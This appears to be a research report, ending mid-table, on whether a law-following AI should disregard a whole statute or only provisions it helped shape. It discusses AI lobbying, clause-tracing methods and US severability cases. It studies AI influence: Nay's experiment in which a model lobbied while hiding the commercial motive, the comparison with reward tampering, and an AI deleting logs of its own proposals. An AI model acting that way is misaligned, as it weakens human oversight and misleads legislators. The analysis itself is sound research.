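# Should an AI disregard a whole statute it influenced, or only some of its provisions?

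## What would it mean for an AI to disregard law it helped to shape?

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An AI agent acts for someone through a computer, for example by sending messages, running software or making payments, rather than only producing text. Lawyers and computer scientists who favour law-following AI argue that law is a better guide for such agents than a list of values written by a company. But AI systems can now draft legislation (Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*), so an AI that follows the law may come to help write the rules that bind it.

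An AI could disregard whatever law its own influence produced and continue with the duties it had before. But legislators rarely adopt a proposal whole. They rewrite it, merge it with other bills, or keep some clauses and drop others. This leaves open whether the AI should disregard the whole statute, a section, a phrase, or only the statute's application to one situation. No published work appears to answer this question. Courts have long had to decide what to do with the rest of a statute when one part is invalid, and some of their reasoning may apply here.

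### Why build an AI around the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for designing AI agents to follow the law. They contrast such agents with the "AI henchman", which is loyal to the person it works for (its principal) and breaks the law when doing so serves the principal and will probably go unpunished. If its principal would have to pay for the damage, a henchman has reason to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about henchmen in government, where immunity doctrines often shield officials and the state from lawsuits after the fact.

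They do not ask AI agents to obey every legal rule. Central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matter more to them than niche regulation, and they would allow an agent to take some legal risk. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it now does on people and organisations, but without giving those agents rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue for having AI agents follow the law because, although its moral legitimacy is imperfect, no other single source of values has more. An agent that simply followed its principal's intentions would help a principal who wanted to commit crimes. Developers could add moral values, but then someone has to choose them. One example they give is from early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and critics concluded that developers were building their own politics into their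 products. O'Keefe and colleagues think law has better credentials. A federal statute in the United States has to pass bodies chosen by different electorates, and courts can then review it. People broadly agree on where to look for law (the constitution, statutes, regulations, decided cases) even when they disagree about what it requires. A court can settle those disagreements with authority, and ethics has no equivalent.

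Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey this line of research and treat law as a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, with other safeguards above it. They also list as an advantage that the standard the AI follows stays up to date as legislatures amend and repeal laws, without the developer having to rewrite it. But an agent that tracks the law in force gains or loses duties each time a legislature acts, including when the legislature acts on the agent's own suggestion. Such an agent could therefore loosen its own rules by lobbying, which an agent built around a fixed list of rules cannot do.

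### The circularity problem

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave an early warning about AI influence on law, based on a modest experiment. He gave a GPT-3.5 model summaries of bills in the United States Congress and descriptions of companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to each company. The model was right 75.1% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 70.9% of the time. Those figures are now only of historical interest, but the second half of the experiment is still relevant. Even in this first demonstration, the AI tried to change particular provisions of bills that other people had written. When it judged a bill relevant, it wrote to the sponsor to ask for extra provisions that would favour the company, and Nay's revised prompt told it to give broader reasons and hide the commercial one. One letter asked that negotiators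 of Medicare drug prices take research costs into account.

Nay argues that legislation is good evidence of what citizens value, because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk their jobs, and that AI systems can learn from it how people want them to behave. If AI starts to influence law in ways that do not directly extend what citizens intend, he argues, that evidence becomes contaminated, and there is no second source of comparable democratic standing to check it against. Nay thinks this could happen without any AI planning it, through a slow drift as many systems nudge policy in an uncoordinated way. He concludes that "we should stop short of AI making law", and admits that he does not know where human-driven influence ends and AI-driven influence begins.

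Kolt and colleagues worry about authority, whereas Nay worries about law as information. In their view, AI systems that shape the law governing AI systems "in effect, write their own law" without any legitimate power to do so. This makes legal alignment less useful for keeping control over AI, and it could distort the rule of law more widely. They see precedents in regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the agency that regulates it, and in legal endogeneity, a term from the sociology of law for when those the law is meant to control end up controlling it. For instance, an employer may devise its own grievance procedure, and courts may later accept that procedure as proof of compliance.

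The precedents are better evidence of the problem than of any particular remedy. We don't expect a bank that lobbied successfully for a lighter rule to keep obeying the stricter one. Asking an AI to do so holds it to a higher standard than human lobbyists, and that needs a reason. The obvious candidate is that people and their associations have a recognised place in democratic politics, with interests that legislators ought to hear, while an AI has no such standing of its own. That reason is weaker if the AI was only passing on what a citizen asked for, which brings back Nay's unanswered question about where to draw the line between human and AI influence.

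Nay would keep AI out of lawmaking, while Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting its role and making sure that humans can still make the consequential decisions. Both proposals try to limit AI's influence before it reaches the law. Kolt, writing alone, expects AI agents to shape "the very rules that govern them" and thinks that lawmaking may in the long run become a joint undertaking of humans and AI. If he is right, such limits will not prevent all AI influence on law, and it makes sense to ask what an AI should do about the influence that remains.

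Alignment researchers call a similar problem reward tampering. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program scores an agent's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. An agent with access to the scoring program may score higher by editing it than by doing the task. For example, a coding agent graded by a set of tests could rewrite the tests. An AI that influences law is in a similar position when it gains by changing the standard used to judge its own conduct. If the period for which it must keep records is shortened, conduct that used to break the law may now comply with it. Exploiting a loophole is different because it leaves the rule unchanged. The analogy is weaker in two respects. A law-following AI treats the law as a limit on how it pursues other goals, so a looser law helps it only where the old one got in the way of those goals. The AI also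 has to go through legislators, who have the authority to change the law and may accept its suggestion because it is a good one.

### Discounting

In this report, discounting is the remedy in which an AI treats a piece of enacted law as not changing the AI's own duties, because the AI influenced that law. The law stays valid for everyone else. The unit of discounting is the piece of law that the AI disregards as a whole.

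An AI that discounts a law takes no view on whether the law is valid. Courts decide that question, and others then rely on their findings. If a statute shortens a record-keeping period and a human-run firm deletes its records on the new schedule, the firm acts lawfully, and the AI should treat the deletion as lawful.

Discounting a law also need not involve breaking it. If the old statute required an AI to keep records for 24 months and the new one requires only 12, an AI that keeps them for 24 complies with both. But discounting and breaking the law are this easy to separate only when the law the AI influenced loosened its duties. If the law instead added a duty to report accidents, an AI that discounted the addition would fail to report them, and so would breach the law whatever its motive.

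Designing an AI to disregard law it helped to shape is at least coherent, because the rules an AI follows are already separate from the rules that legally bind it. Kolt and colleagues propose that an AI comply with the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to the AI. Designers choose which rules an AI follows, and they could leave out its own contributions to the law.

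The closest thing to discounting in the literature concerns courts. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent judge whether an action is legal, when the law is unclear, by predicting what a court would rule. The prediction must not count on the agent bribing a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or talking the president into a pardon. They compare this to a federal court predicting how a state's highest court would read state law. It would be improper for the federal judges to reason that the swing vote on the state court is easily bribed.

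Extending this to legislatures would mean that an AI working out its duties ignores laws it brought about itself. O'Keefe and colleagues do not take that step, and their reasoning does not quite support it. They point out that bribery and pardons may change how a case ends without bearing on whether the conduct was legal. An enacted statute does bear on that, because after the vote the conduct is legal for the AI as for anyone else. The case for discounting law the AI influenced therefore has to rest on legitimacy. The reasons for trusting law as a guide apply poorly to the part that the AI supplied.

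Discounting law that an AI helped to shape faces a serious objection. Discussing unjust laws, Kolt and colleagues warn that an AI which selects the laws it will follow could add to legal uncertainty, undermine equal application and in time erode the rule of law. Discounting is a form of selection. A fixed rule would leave the AI less discretion than a general licence to judge which laws deserve obedience, but the AI would still have some discretion if the rule didn't specify whether to discount whole statutes or individual provisions.

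### The example act

The candidate rules can be tested on an invented statute, the example act, but some terms of legislative procedure need defining first. A bill is a draft law before a legislature. A committee is a smaller group of legislators that examines the bill and may rewrite it. An amendment is a change to a bill's text, or a change that a new act makes to an older one. A provision is a separately numbered part of a statute, such as a section. Enactment is the final step, when the bill becomes law, normally after a vote on the whole text.

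The setting is a country that already places duties on AI agents. Its existing law makes them keep action logs, the records of what they did and when, for at least 24 months, and get human approval for payments above $1,000. The law covers agents whether or not another AI supervises them. One such agent, which does work under another AI's supervision, sends a legislator proposals to cut log retention to 6 months, to adopt a new definition of "agent" and to end human approval of payments. The legislature rejects the payments proposal. It enacts this:

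| Section | What it provides | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | A definition of "agent" that leaves out systems supervised by another AI | The AI's own words |
| s2 | Agents must keep action logs for at least 12 months | The committee's rewrite of the AI's 6 months |
| s3 | Agents must report incidents within 72 hours | Merged in from another member's bill |
| s4 | A new inspectorate, whose requests agents must answer | Added in exchange for votes for s2 |
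| s5 | If one provision is invalid, the rest stay in force | A standard severability clause |

The definition in s1 replaces the old one, so it determines who owes every other duty, old or new. This gives the AI more than the table shows. Legislators refused to end human approval of payments, yet an AI supervised by another AI no longer needs that approval, because it no longer counts as an agent. Still, s1 is not suspicious on its face, since an honest drafter might well want to narrow the definition. O'Keefe and colleagues think any legal definition of "AI agent" will be hard to draw, because a demanding one misses systems that raise the same problems and a broad one covers far too many.

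### What "influenced" picks out

If an AI is told to disregard law it influenced, it has to know what counts as influence. An AI influenced a provision if the provision's wording, content or enactment depended on something the AI did. Whether it should disregard the whole statute or only some provisions depends on which kind of dependence counts.

If influence is judged by wording, only s1 qualifies, and s2 does not, although it halves a duty that the AI had asked to have cut. If influence is judged by content, s2 qualifies too. The committee chose the figure of 12, but it was responding to a proposal of 6, and without that proposal the figure would presumably still be 24. A test based on enactment covers more provisions. Nothing in s4 came from the AI, and its supporters may have wanted inspectors precisely because they distrusted AI agents, but s4 was included in exchange for s2 and would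 not be in the act without it. Whether s3 qualifies depends on whether the other member's bill could have passed alone. If it needed the AI's bill to pass, s3 also owes its enactment to the AI, and the whole act qualifies. Even the rejected proposal may have had an effect, since legislators who have refused one request can find it easier to grant the others.

The choice has practical consequences for the AI that made the proposals. For simplicity, we assume that the earlier law applies again wherever the AI disregards a section.

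| What the AI disregards | Keep action logs | Report incidents | Answer inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| s1 | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| s1 and s2 | 24 months | Yes | Yes |
| s1, s2 and s4 | 24 months | Yes | No |
| The whole act | 24 months | No | No |

In the first three rows of the table, disregarding more of the act leaves the AI with heavier duties. Below those rows, disregarding more frees the AI from duties that human legislators wrote and that the AI never asked for. So neither disregarding as much as possible nor disregarding as little as possible is a safe rule. The severability clause (s5) does not settle how much to disregard, because it applies when a provision is invalid, and discounting leaves every section valid.

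The AI could also disregard only part of a section. Within s1, it could disregard the phrase that excludes supervised systems and keep the rest of its own definition. Or it could accept s1 as it applies to other agents and refuse to apply it to itself. Several of these choices depend on facts about the legislature that are not in the text of the act: whether anyone else wanted shorter retention, how many legislators voted for the act because of s4, and whether the incident-reporting bill already had no chance of passing.

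## What happens to a proposal before it becomes law, and can its clauses still be traced?

To disregard only the provisions it influenced, an AI first has to find them in the finished act. This can be hard, because many bills change a great deal between introduction and the final vote. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) found that 62% of the bills that became law in the United States Congress of 2009–10 grew longer before passage. Excluding minor laws, the average law was two to four times as long as the original bill, depending on whether a few giant laws are counted.

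### How proposals change

In the House of Representatives, a proposal normally goes to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites the office's testimony to Congress that in 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. These lawyers are supposed to change the wording but not the policy. If they had redrafted s1 of the example act, the definition that excludes systems supervised by another AI, they might have kept the exclusion but none of the AI's phrases. A test of influence based on wording would then miss s1, even though it still did what the AI wanted.

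Committees can also change the policy by amending a bill line by line or replacing its whole text with a substitute, and a chair who dislikes a bill can start again with a new one. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a 2018 LegBranch article by the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson, gives an example. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill on motor vehicle safety stalled in the Commerce Committee. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill with much of Ribicoff's language in it. That bill became law in 1966, but the official record doesn't credit Ribicoff for the language.

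Sometimes a legislature replaces a bill's whole text and keeps only its number. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010, began as a seven-page proposal to help members of the armed forces with their mortgages. The Senate replaced the mortgage provisions with its health care plan, and the final act ran to 906 pages. Legislators in Hawaii called this tactic "gut and replace". The state's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2021 on the ground that it deprives interested people of the chance to comment (Civil Beat, 2021). The early history of such a bill contains nothing about the law it became.

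Legislators also merge bills, which is how the example act acquired s3, the duty to report incidents. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call a bill that becomes law inside another bill a "hitchhiker". They searched two decades of congressional lawmaking for complete bills that ended up inside others. According to their summary for LegBranch, about half of all bills that become law are hitchhikers, and more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. The real amount of borrowing must be larger, because they did not count bills from earlier Congresses or bills that supplied only some of their clauses.

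If laws about AI follow the same pattern, an AI that disregarded every act it had influenced would regularly disregard bills that other people wrote. It is harder to say whether the AI's influence helped those bills pass. Only about 300 of the 10,000 or so bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, so many hitchhikers may have had no other way to pass. Wilkerson and colleagues describe the case of Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had worked for years on making nursing homes more transparent. They think he probably could not have passed a separate bill in a Congress that Democrats controlled, but his language went into the Affordable Care Act. Democratic leaders kept it there even after he announced that he would oppose the act. So his provision depended on the larger bill, but it apparently wasn't included in exchange for his vote. The same could be true of s3.

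A legislature can also take one clause from a bill and leave the rest. Senator Jeff Merkley's bill on breastfeeding at work never left committee, but its requirement that employers give nursing mothers break time is now in the Affordable Care Act. Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law* explains that GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, connects a bill to an enacted law when the law contains at least about a third of the bill's provisions. The AI in the example act made three proposals, and the legislature adopted one of them, s1, word for word, so the AI would barely qualify under that rule. If it had made twenty proposals and only s1 had been adopted, it would not qualify, even if s1 was the one it cared about.

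An idea can spread much further than the text that first expressed it. The Affordable Care Act required people to buy health insurance, and most Americans think of that requirement as a Democratic policy. Wilkerson and colleagues point out that in Congress it first appeared in Republican bills of 1993, as an alternative to President Clinton's plan. Massachusetts adopted it in 2006 under Mitt Romney, a Republican governor. Romney said he had got the idea from Newt Gingrich, who had got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The foundation may well have influenced the content of the provision that Congress enacted in 2010, but it would be strange to say that the foundation wrote it.

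Finally, a clause can pass and still not take effect. In California, if two bills passed in the same year amend the same section of law, the bill enacted last prevails and the earlier change is lost. California Globe describes how drafters avoid this by adding alternative versions of the section to each bill, in case the other bill also passes. One bill on making Juneteenth a state holiday had 12 such amendments. An AI whose wording appears in one of these versions has to check which version became law before deciding what to disregard.

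### How to trace a clause by its words

The standard way to trace a clause is a form of plagiarism detection. Wilkerson and colleagues divided every published version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10 into 119,704 sections and looked for sections that shared text. They chose sections because, under federal law, each one should contain, as nearly as possible, a single proposition. They removed ten-word sequences that appear in very many bills, then kept only pairs of sections with at least five of the remaining sequences in common. This reduced 7.2 billion possible pairs to about 1.6 million.

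They then scored each pair with the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It finds the stretches of two texts that match best. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched character subtracts 1. If one text contains words that the other lacks, the gap subtracts 5 points, plus half a point for each character in it. The score never falls below zero, so unrelated text around the matching stretch doesn't lower the result. This matters for legislation because a borrowed clause often sits in a section that is otherwise new. For the breastfeeding provision, the matching text made up only 59% of the section in Merkley's bill and 55% of the section in the act.

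A high score shows that two sections share words, but not necessarily that they share a policy. To check for shared policy, three people read 3,400 matches involving the Affordable Care Act and judged whether both texts gave someone the same legal power or duty. Only about 16% of the matches did. Wilkerson and colleagues used these judgements to set a cut-off score of 1,046 and to train a filter for boilerplate, the standard clauses that appear in bills of every kind.

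The method matched 312 of the act's 432 substantive sections to sections in 204 earlier bills, only four of which had become law on their own. About a quarter of the 204 bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act. So even a very long and partisan statute can contain many provisions traceable to earlier bills, and the votes on the statute are a poor guide to who wrote them.

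A closer parallel to an AI's proposals is model legislation, which interest groups write and hand to friendly legislators. USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation of it in 2019. Their reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used a computer to compare them with nearly a million bills introduced in Congress and the states, mostly between 2010 and 2018. The Center for Public Integrity's *About this report* explains that the system scored a bill only if it shared a keyword and a six-word sequence with a model. The score, out of 100, reflected the length of the longest shared sequence and the number of shared sequences of at least five and at least ten words. USA Today and the Arizona Republic counted only bills that scored 80 or more. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they found at least 10,000 bills copied almost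 entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

Those numbers are minimums, because many groups don't publish their model bills and the reporters could search only for texts they had. A search for an AI's influence would also undercount it, because an investigator who doesn't have the AI's proposal wouldn't know what to look for in an act.

Other researchers use a simpler measure, the Jaccard coefficient. It divides what two texts have in common by everything that appears in either of them, so it runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same contents). Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, applied it to 911,711 sections of House bills from 1989 to 2015, treating a coefficient above 0.35 as a probable match. They found 17,013 cases in which a section from one member's unsuccessful bill appeared in someone else's later bill. Their version ignores word order,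 though they accept that order can change the meaning of a clause. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, which rates members of Congress, instead applies the coefficient to runs of five words, which takes word order into account.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI behind the example act sent the legislator these two clauses:

- Agent means a software system that acts for a person, other than a system that another AI system supervises.
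- An agent must keep action logs for at least 6 months.

The legislature enacted the first clause unchanged as s1. It changed 6 months to 12 in the second, which became s2. The old law had the same sentence as s2, but with 24 months. To keep the arithmetic short, we can compare words rather than characters, adding 2 points for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. The clause in s1 has 19 words, so it scores 38, the maximum. In s2, ten of the eleven words match, so it scores 20 − 1 = 19 out of 22.

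The Jaccard coefficient of s2 is 10/12, or 0.83, because the two sentences share ten of their twelve distinct words. With runs of five words, they share five of nine runs, so the coefficient is 0.56.

| Comparison | Alignment score | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, five-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and the AI's draft | 38 of 38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| s2 and the AI's draft | 19 of 22 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
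| s2 and the old law | 19 of 22 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The result for s1 is useful because the exclusion of supervised systems appears in both the AI's draft and the act, and the old law had nothing like it. The result for s2 doesn't help, because s2 resembles the old law exactly as much as it resembles the AI's draft. The committee could have written the same sentence by changing one number in the old statute.

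A text comparison works better if it covers only what is new since the old law, but it would then find no influence on s2. The only new text in s2 is the number 12, which the AI never proposed. The committee was presumably still responding to the AI's proposal, though confirming this would require the committee's papers or its members' recollections.

The method that Wilkerson and colleagues used can also miss short provisions. With 2 points per matching character, a match needs more than 520 matching characters to pass their cut-off. The whole of s1 has only about 106 characters, so the method would miss it even though the legislature copied it exactly. They designed the method for sections that are usually much longer. An investigator could lower the cut-off, but short matches are much more likely to be boilerplate or coincidence.

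### Shared words without influence

In tests on matches that the three readers had already judged, Wilkerson and colleagues' method found 97% of the shared policies, but 35% of the matches it picked out were not shared policies. Most of these errors were boilerplate that the filter had failed to remove, and the researchers then added more examples to improve it. The severability clause in s5 of the example act is also boilerplate. If the AI's draft had ended with a standard severability clause too, s5 would match it perfectly, but the match would not be evidence that s5 came from the draft.

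The opposite problem is a small edit that changes what a clause does. Members of every Congress introduce hundreds of bills to suspend import duties on particular products, and two such bills may differ only in the few characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre. In s1, replacing "other than" with "including" would keep 17 of the AI's 19 words but bring supervised systems explicitly under the law, the reverse of what the AI asked for. Wilkerson and colleagues print a real example, though they use it to illustrate a successful match. Merkley's bill required employers to make reasonable efforts to provide nursing mothers with a private place, whereas the act requires them to provide it. The two texts clearly share a policy, but the enacted duty is stricter.

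Legislators might take a weak duty from an AI's draft and make it stronger, while keeping most of the AI's wording. If the AI then disregarded the provision because of its own influence on it, it would free itself from the stricter requirement that humans added.

Two texts may also match because both copied a third. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a search tool for state bills, matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill almost word for word with a 2012 Louisiana bill. The differences were mostly misspellings and formatting, such as "16" for "sixteen". The match is strong evidence of copying, but it alone doesn't show whether Wisconsin copied Louisiana or both used the same model. AI systems make this problem worse. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who points out that language models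 learn from existing laws and may make new ones conform to them. If an AI proposes a definition that is common in other states' statutes, legislators could have found the same definition without it.

Dates can only partly show which bill influenced which. The Affordable Care Act took over a bill on an unrelated subject, so earlier health bills could have influenced its text, but not the reverse. Most acts, however, are public in some version for months or years before they pass, and language in other bills may come from them during that time. Wilkerson and colleagues accept that comparing texts cannot establish causation. When they say that a particular bill influenced the Affordable Care Act, they also rely on context, such as Representative Carolyn Maloney's statement that a provision of the breastfeeding bill, whose House version she had introduced, had become law.

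### Influence without shared words

The reporters who counted model bills estimated that another 10,000 bills probably borrowed from a model but fell below their cut-off. They acknowledged that their system would not flag a bill if legislators had put a model's idea in their own words, and nobody knows how many such bills there are.

A Vermont bill shows how an AI can influence legislation in this way. McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House who regularly uses language models for research. She had asked them how other states protect the data that governments hold, and their answers pointed her to California's State Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about its work on the subject, and later introduced a bill based on the California law. A text comparison would link her bill to that law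 but not to the AI, although she might never have introduced the bill without the AI's answers.

The bill's content depended on something the AI did, so a broad test of influence would have the AI disregard the law. But California's legislature had written the policy, an advocacy group had looked at it, and an elected representative chose it. The AI did roughly what a good librarian does. Once most legislators use AI for research, that test would cover a large share of legislation, and the AI would be disregarding laws for which it bears very little responsibility.

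An AI can also influence a law by keeping something out of it. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the most important legislators today are those who can shape what a large package includes and leaves out, and that counts of shared text still miss much of this influence. Suppose the AI had persuaded the committee to drop a requirement for annual audits. The act would contain no provision about audits, so the AI would have nothing to disregard, whatever unit it used. Discounting can deal with a clause that an AI got enacted, but it has no obvious way to deal with one that an AI got removed.

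Text comparison also can't always show whether several matching sections contain several policies or a single policy spread over them. For this reason, Eatough and Preece gave a legislator credit only once for each later bill, however many sections matched. An AI that disregards influenced provisions one at a time faces the same uncertainty. If its proposal became a duty in one section and an exception in another, it could disregard the duty and keep the exception, or the reverse, and end up with a rule that nobody proposed.

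### Laws that AI systems have helped to write

In the real cases so far, AI's contribution has ranged from a whole text to a single clause. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written for one of its members. For a law like that, disregarding only the provisions an AI influenced is nearly the same as disregarding the whole law. In the same year, according to McQue, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution in Congress whose text came from ChatGPT. It only expressed support for Congress's interest in AI, so it would have placed no duties on anyone.

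An Arizona law on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) is a better test. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* mentions that a Republican state representative used ChatGPT to write part of the bill. If ChatGPT were a law-following AI, it would set aside the entire law if it disregarded whole acts, but only the part it wrote if it disregarded provisions. Setting aside only that part seems more sensible, at least if the rest of the law still makes sense without it.

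AI drafting seems to be becoming routine in Congress, although the evidence is thin. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-drafted bills are straining the Office of Legislative Counsel, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. The report's best-known claim, included in Stan's summary, is that counsel spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would drafting them from scratch. That claim comes from one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology, and nobody appears to have measured it. Four staff members involved in drafting also told Politico that using AI is becoming normal in the House.

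If the claim about repairs is even roughly right, the more counsel rewrite an AI's draft, the less of its wording survives, though its choice of what to regulate may survive quite well. That would make the AI's influence harder to trace through the wording. Some AI wording may also get through because counsel are under pressure and don't have time to replace it. The office has 59% more attorneys than it had six years earlier, but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% of them have served for less than ten years.

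Representative Anna Paulina Luna gave a more reassuring account in 2026, after the phrase "Claude responded" and a time stamp appeared in the published summary of her amendment to a defence bill. She said her staff had used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. She wrote that all House bill text comes from legislative counsel, who are not allowed to use AI. The two accounts are compatible, because a ban on AI in counsel's office doesn't prevent a member's staff from sending counsel an AI-written draft.

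Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists who use AI to write amendments and give them directly to a committee's chair. Such text could become law without review by a legislative lawyer. She did not know of a case where this had happened. If it does happen, the resulting clauses will probably be the easiest to trace by their wording and the least examined by legislators.

### The AI system and the company behind it

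The company that makes an AI can influence a law without involving the AI. If OpenAI's lobbyists persuaded a senator to delete a clause, ChatGPT would have had no part in it. In Arizona, by contrast, ChatGPT supplied text at a legislator's request, which would count as ChatGPT's influence even if OpenAI had not known about the bill.

The two kinds of influence can combine, because a company decides how to train its system and what instructions to give it. McQue mentions reports that the Trump administration plans to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transport regulations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Suppose a regulation on driverless cars adopted Gemini's wording and suited Waymo. Google might have trained Gemini to produce such wording, Gemini might have picked it up from existing regulations, or the officials might have asked for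 it. Comparing the texts would give the same result in all three cases, so telling them apart would require the prompts, the system's instructions and some knowledge of how Google trained it.

Another difficulty is that many copies of the same AI system run at once. A copy of ChatGPT answering a question about deepfakes today has no memory of how another copy helped in Arizona. Anyone writing a rule about laws that "the AI" influenced has to specify whether that means the copy, the model or every model from the same developer. If it means the model, no copy can apply the rule from memory, so someone has to give it a record of the laws the model influenced.

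### What records could add

Without a record, an investigator is unlikely to be able to tell from its style whether an AI wrote a single clause. Statistical detectors rely on patterns that build up over many words, and s1 has only 19. Statutes are also formulaic. Two drafters who want to set a minimum period for keeping logs will write nearly the same sentence, whether or not either is an AI, and counsel will then edit both into the same house style. Even a perfect detector would establish only that some AI wrote the words, not which AI it was or whether the clause would have been different without it.

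Version records are more promising. If a legislature publishes each version of a bill with its date, an investigator can see when a phrase first appeared. If the exclusion in s1 was in the bill before the AI made its proposal, the AI didn't put it there. If it appeared a week afterwards in the same words, the AI is a likely source. But the records that legislatures publish now are often incomplete. For the Senate's version of the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, the first public text was the one that came out of committee. Official lists of related bills are no substitute. The Congressional Research Service's list connected thirteen bills to the Affordable Care Act, but Wilkerson and colleagues found that five of them had supplied none of its policies. Two of those five were about mortgages for members of the armed forces. House counsel also prepare almost three times as many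 bills as members introduce, so much drafting happens before any version is public.

Drafting logs could fill part of that gap. A useful log would record what the user asked for, what the AI wrote and when, and ideally what the user kept. The request matters as much as the answer, because different requests can lead to identical enacted text. If a legislator asked for a definition of "agent" that excludes supervised systems, the idea was the legislator's and the AI supplied only the words. If the legislator asked only for a definition and the AI added the exclusion unprompted, the AI also influenced the content of the law.

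Logs would still not show what happened in the committee room, and legislators have good reasons to keep their early drafts confidential. The logs may also be deleted too soon. A Congress sits for two years, and a proposal made in its first months may not become law until its last. Once s2 is in force, an AI may delete any log older than 12 months, which could include the record that it proposed s2 if the bill passed slowly.

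## How do United States courts keep part of a statute when another part is invalid?

Even if the AI behind the example act has good records showing that s1 and s2 came from its proposals, it still has to decide whether to follow the other sections. American judges face a similar decision when one part of a statute violates the Constitution. They may keep the rest of the statute in force or hold that the rest is invalid too. Lawyers call this the question of severability. A court severs an invalid part when it drops that part and keeps the rest.

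### The standard test

The usual test comes from the Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it tried to protect workers who would lose their jobs as a result. Airlines that had operated under the old system had to offer vacancies to these workers before hiring anyone else, although they could first recall their own former staff. The Secretary of Labor could issue regulations for the programme, but either house of Congress could block them by passing a resolution within 60 legislative days. In 1983 the Court had ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional. Fourteen airlines argued that the duty to hire was therefore invalid too.

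The courts disagreed about how much of the act to remove. The trial court struck down the whole employee programme, which was one section of the act, and left the rest alone. The appeals court removed only the veto, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed.

The Court started from a presumption that judges should invalidate no more of a statute than they have to. Judges remove the invalid part and keep the rest, unless the rest fails one of two tests. Under the operability test, the rest must be "fully operative as a law". It fails if it is so entangled with the invalid part that judges would have to rewrite the statute to make it work. Under the intent test, the rest fails only if it is evident that the legislature would not have enacted it without the invalid part, so judges keep it when in doubt.

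Operability rarely decides a case. The law professor William Baude (2023) suggests in *Severability First Principles* that something like it may have mattered in *Hill v. Wallace* (1922). Congress had taxed futures contracts unless traders made them through approved exchanges that followed certain regulations. The Court struck down the tax and held that the regulations fell too, because the tax was the penalty that made people comply with them.

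In *Alaska Airlines*, the operability test did not help, because Congress expects a law with a legislative veto to run normally as long as neither house uses the veto. The Court gave more weight to intent. A veto lets Congress give power to an official while keeping some control over it, and Congress might refuse to give very broad or controversial powers without that control. The judges therefore had to decide how important the veto had been to the original legislative bargain.

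The court found that the veto had hardly mattered. The act already specified which airlines had to hire and which workers they had to take, so the Secretary had only minor tasks and Congress had little to veto. The Secretary also had to send regulations to two committees and wait 30 days, which gave Congress another chance to object. The Senate voted 85 to 7 against deleting the employee programme, and the House passed a version without a veto. Only one legislator mentioned the veto during the deliberations, and he routinely asked for vetoes in all sorts of bills.

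The judges used successive versions of a bill, votes and speeches to find out how much legislators cared about a clause. An AI would need much the same records to trace its influence, but they are weaker evidence of who first suggested a clause.

Under the intent test, judges only compare the statute that remains with having no such statute. They don't try to work out what Congress would have written if it had known about the defect. The airlines complained that the appeals court had asked whether Congress would have preferred no protection for workers at all to protection without the veto, but the Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with that question.

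### Opposite results in Murphy and Barr

In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court used the same test to strike down an entire statute. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, Congress passed the statute in 1992 to stop sports betting from spreading. It barred states from sponsoring, operating, advertising, promoting, licensing or authorising sports betting, and barred private people from sponsoring, operating, advertising or promoting it under a state's law. Twenty years later New Jersey authorised sports betting anyway, and the sports leagues sued.

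The Court held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, so the bans on authorising and licensing were invalid. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote for the majority, then considered the other bans in turn.

| Remaining ban | Why the majority did not keep it |
|---|---|
| States operating betting | Congress saw state lotteries as fairly harmless and would hardly have banned them while states could authorise betting in casinos |
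| States sponsoring or promoting betting | The Court could find no clear line between these and operating it |
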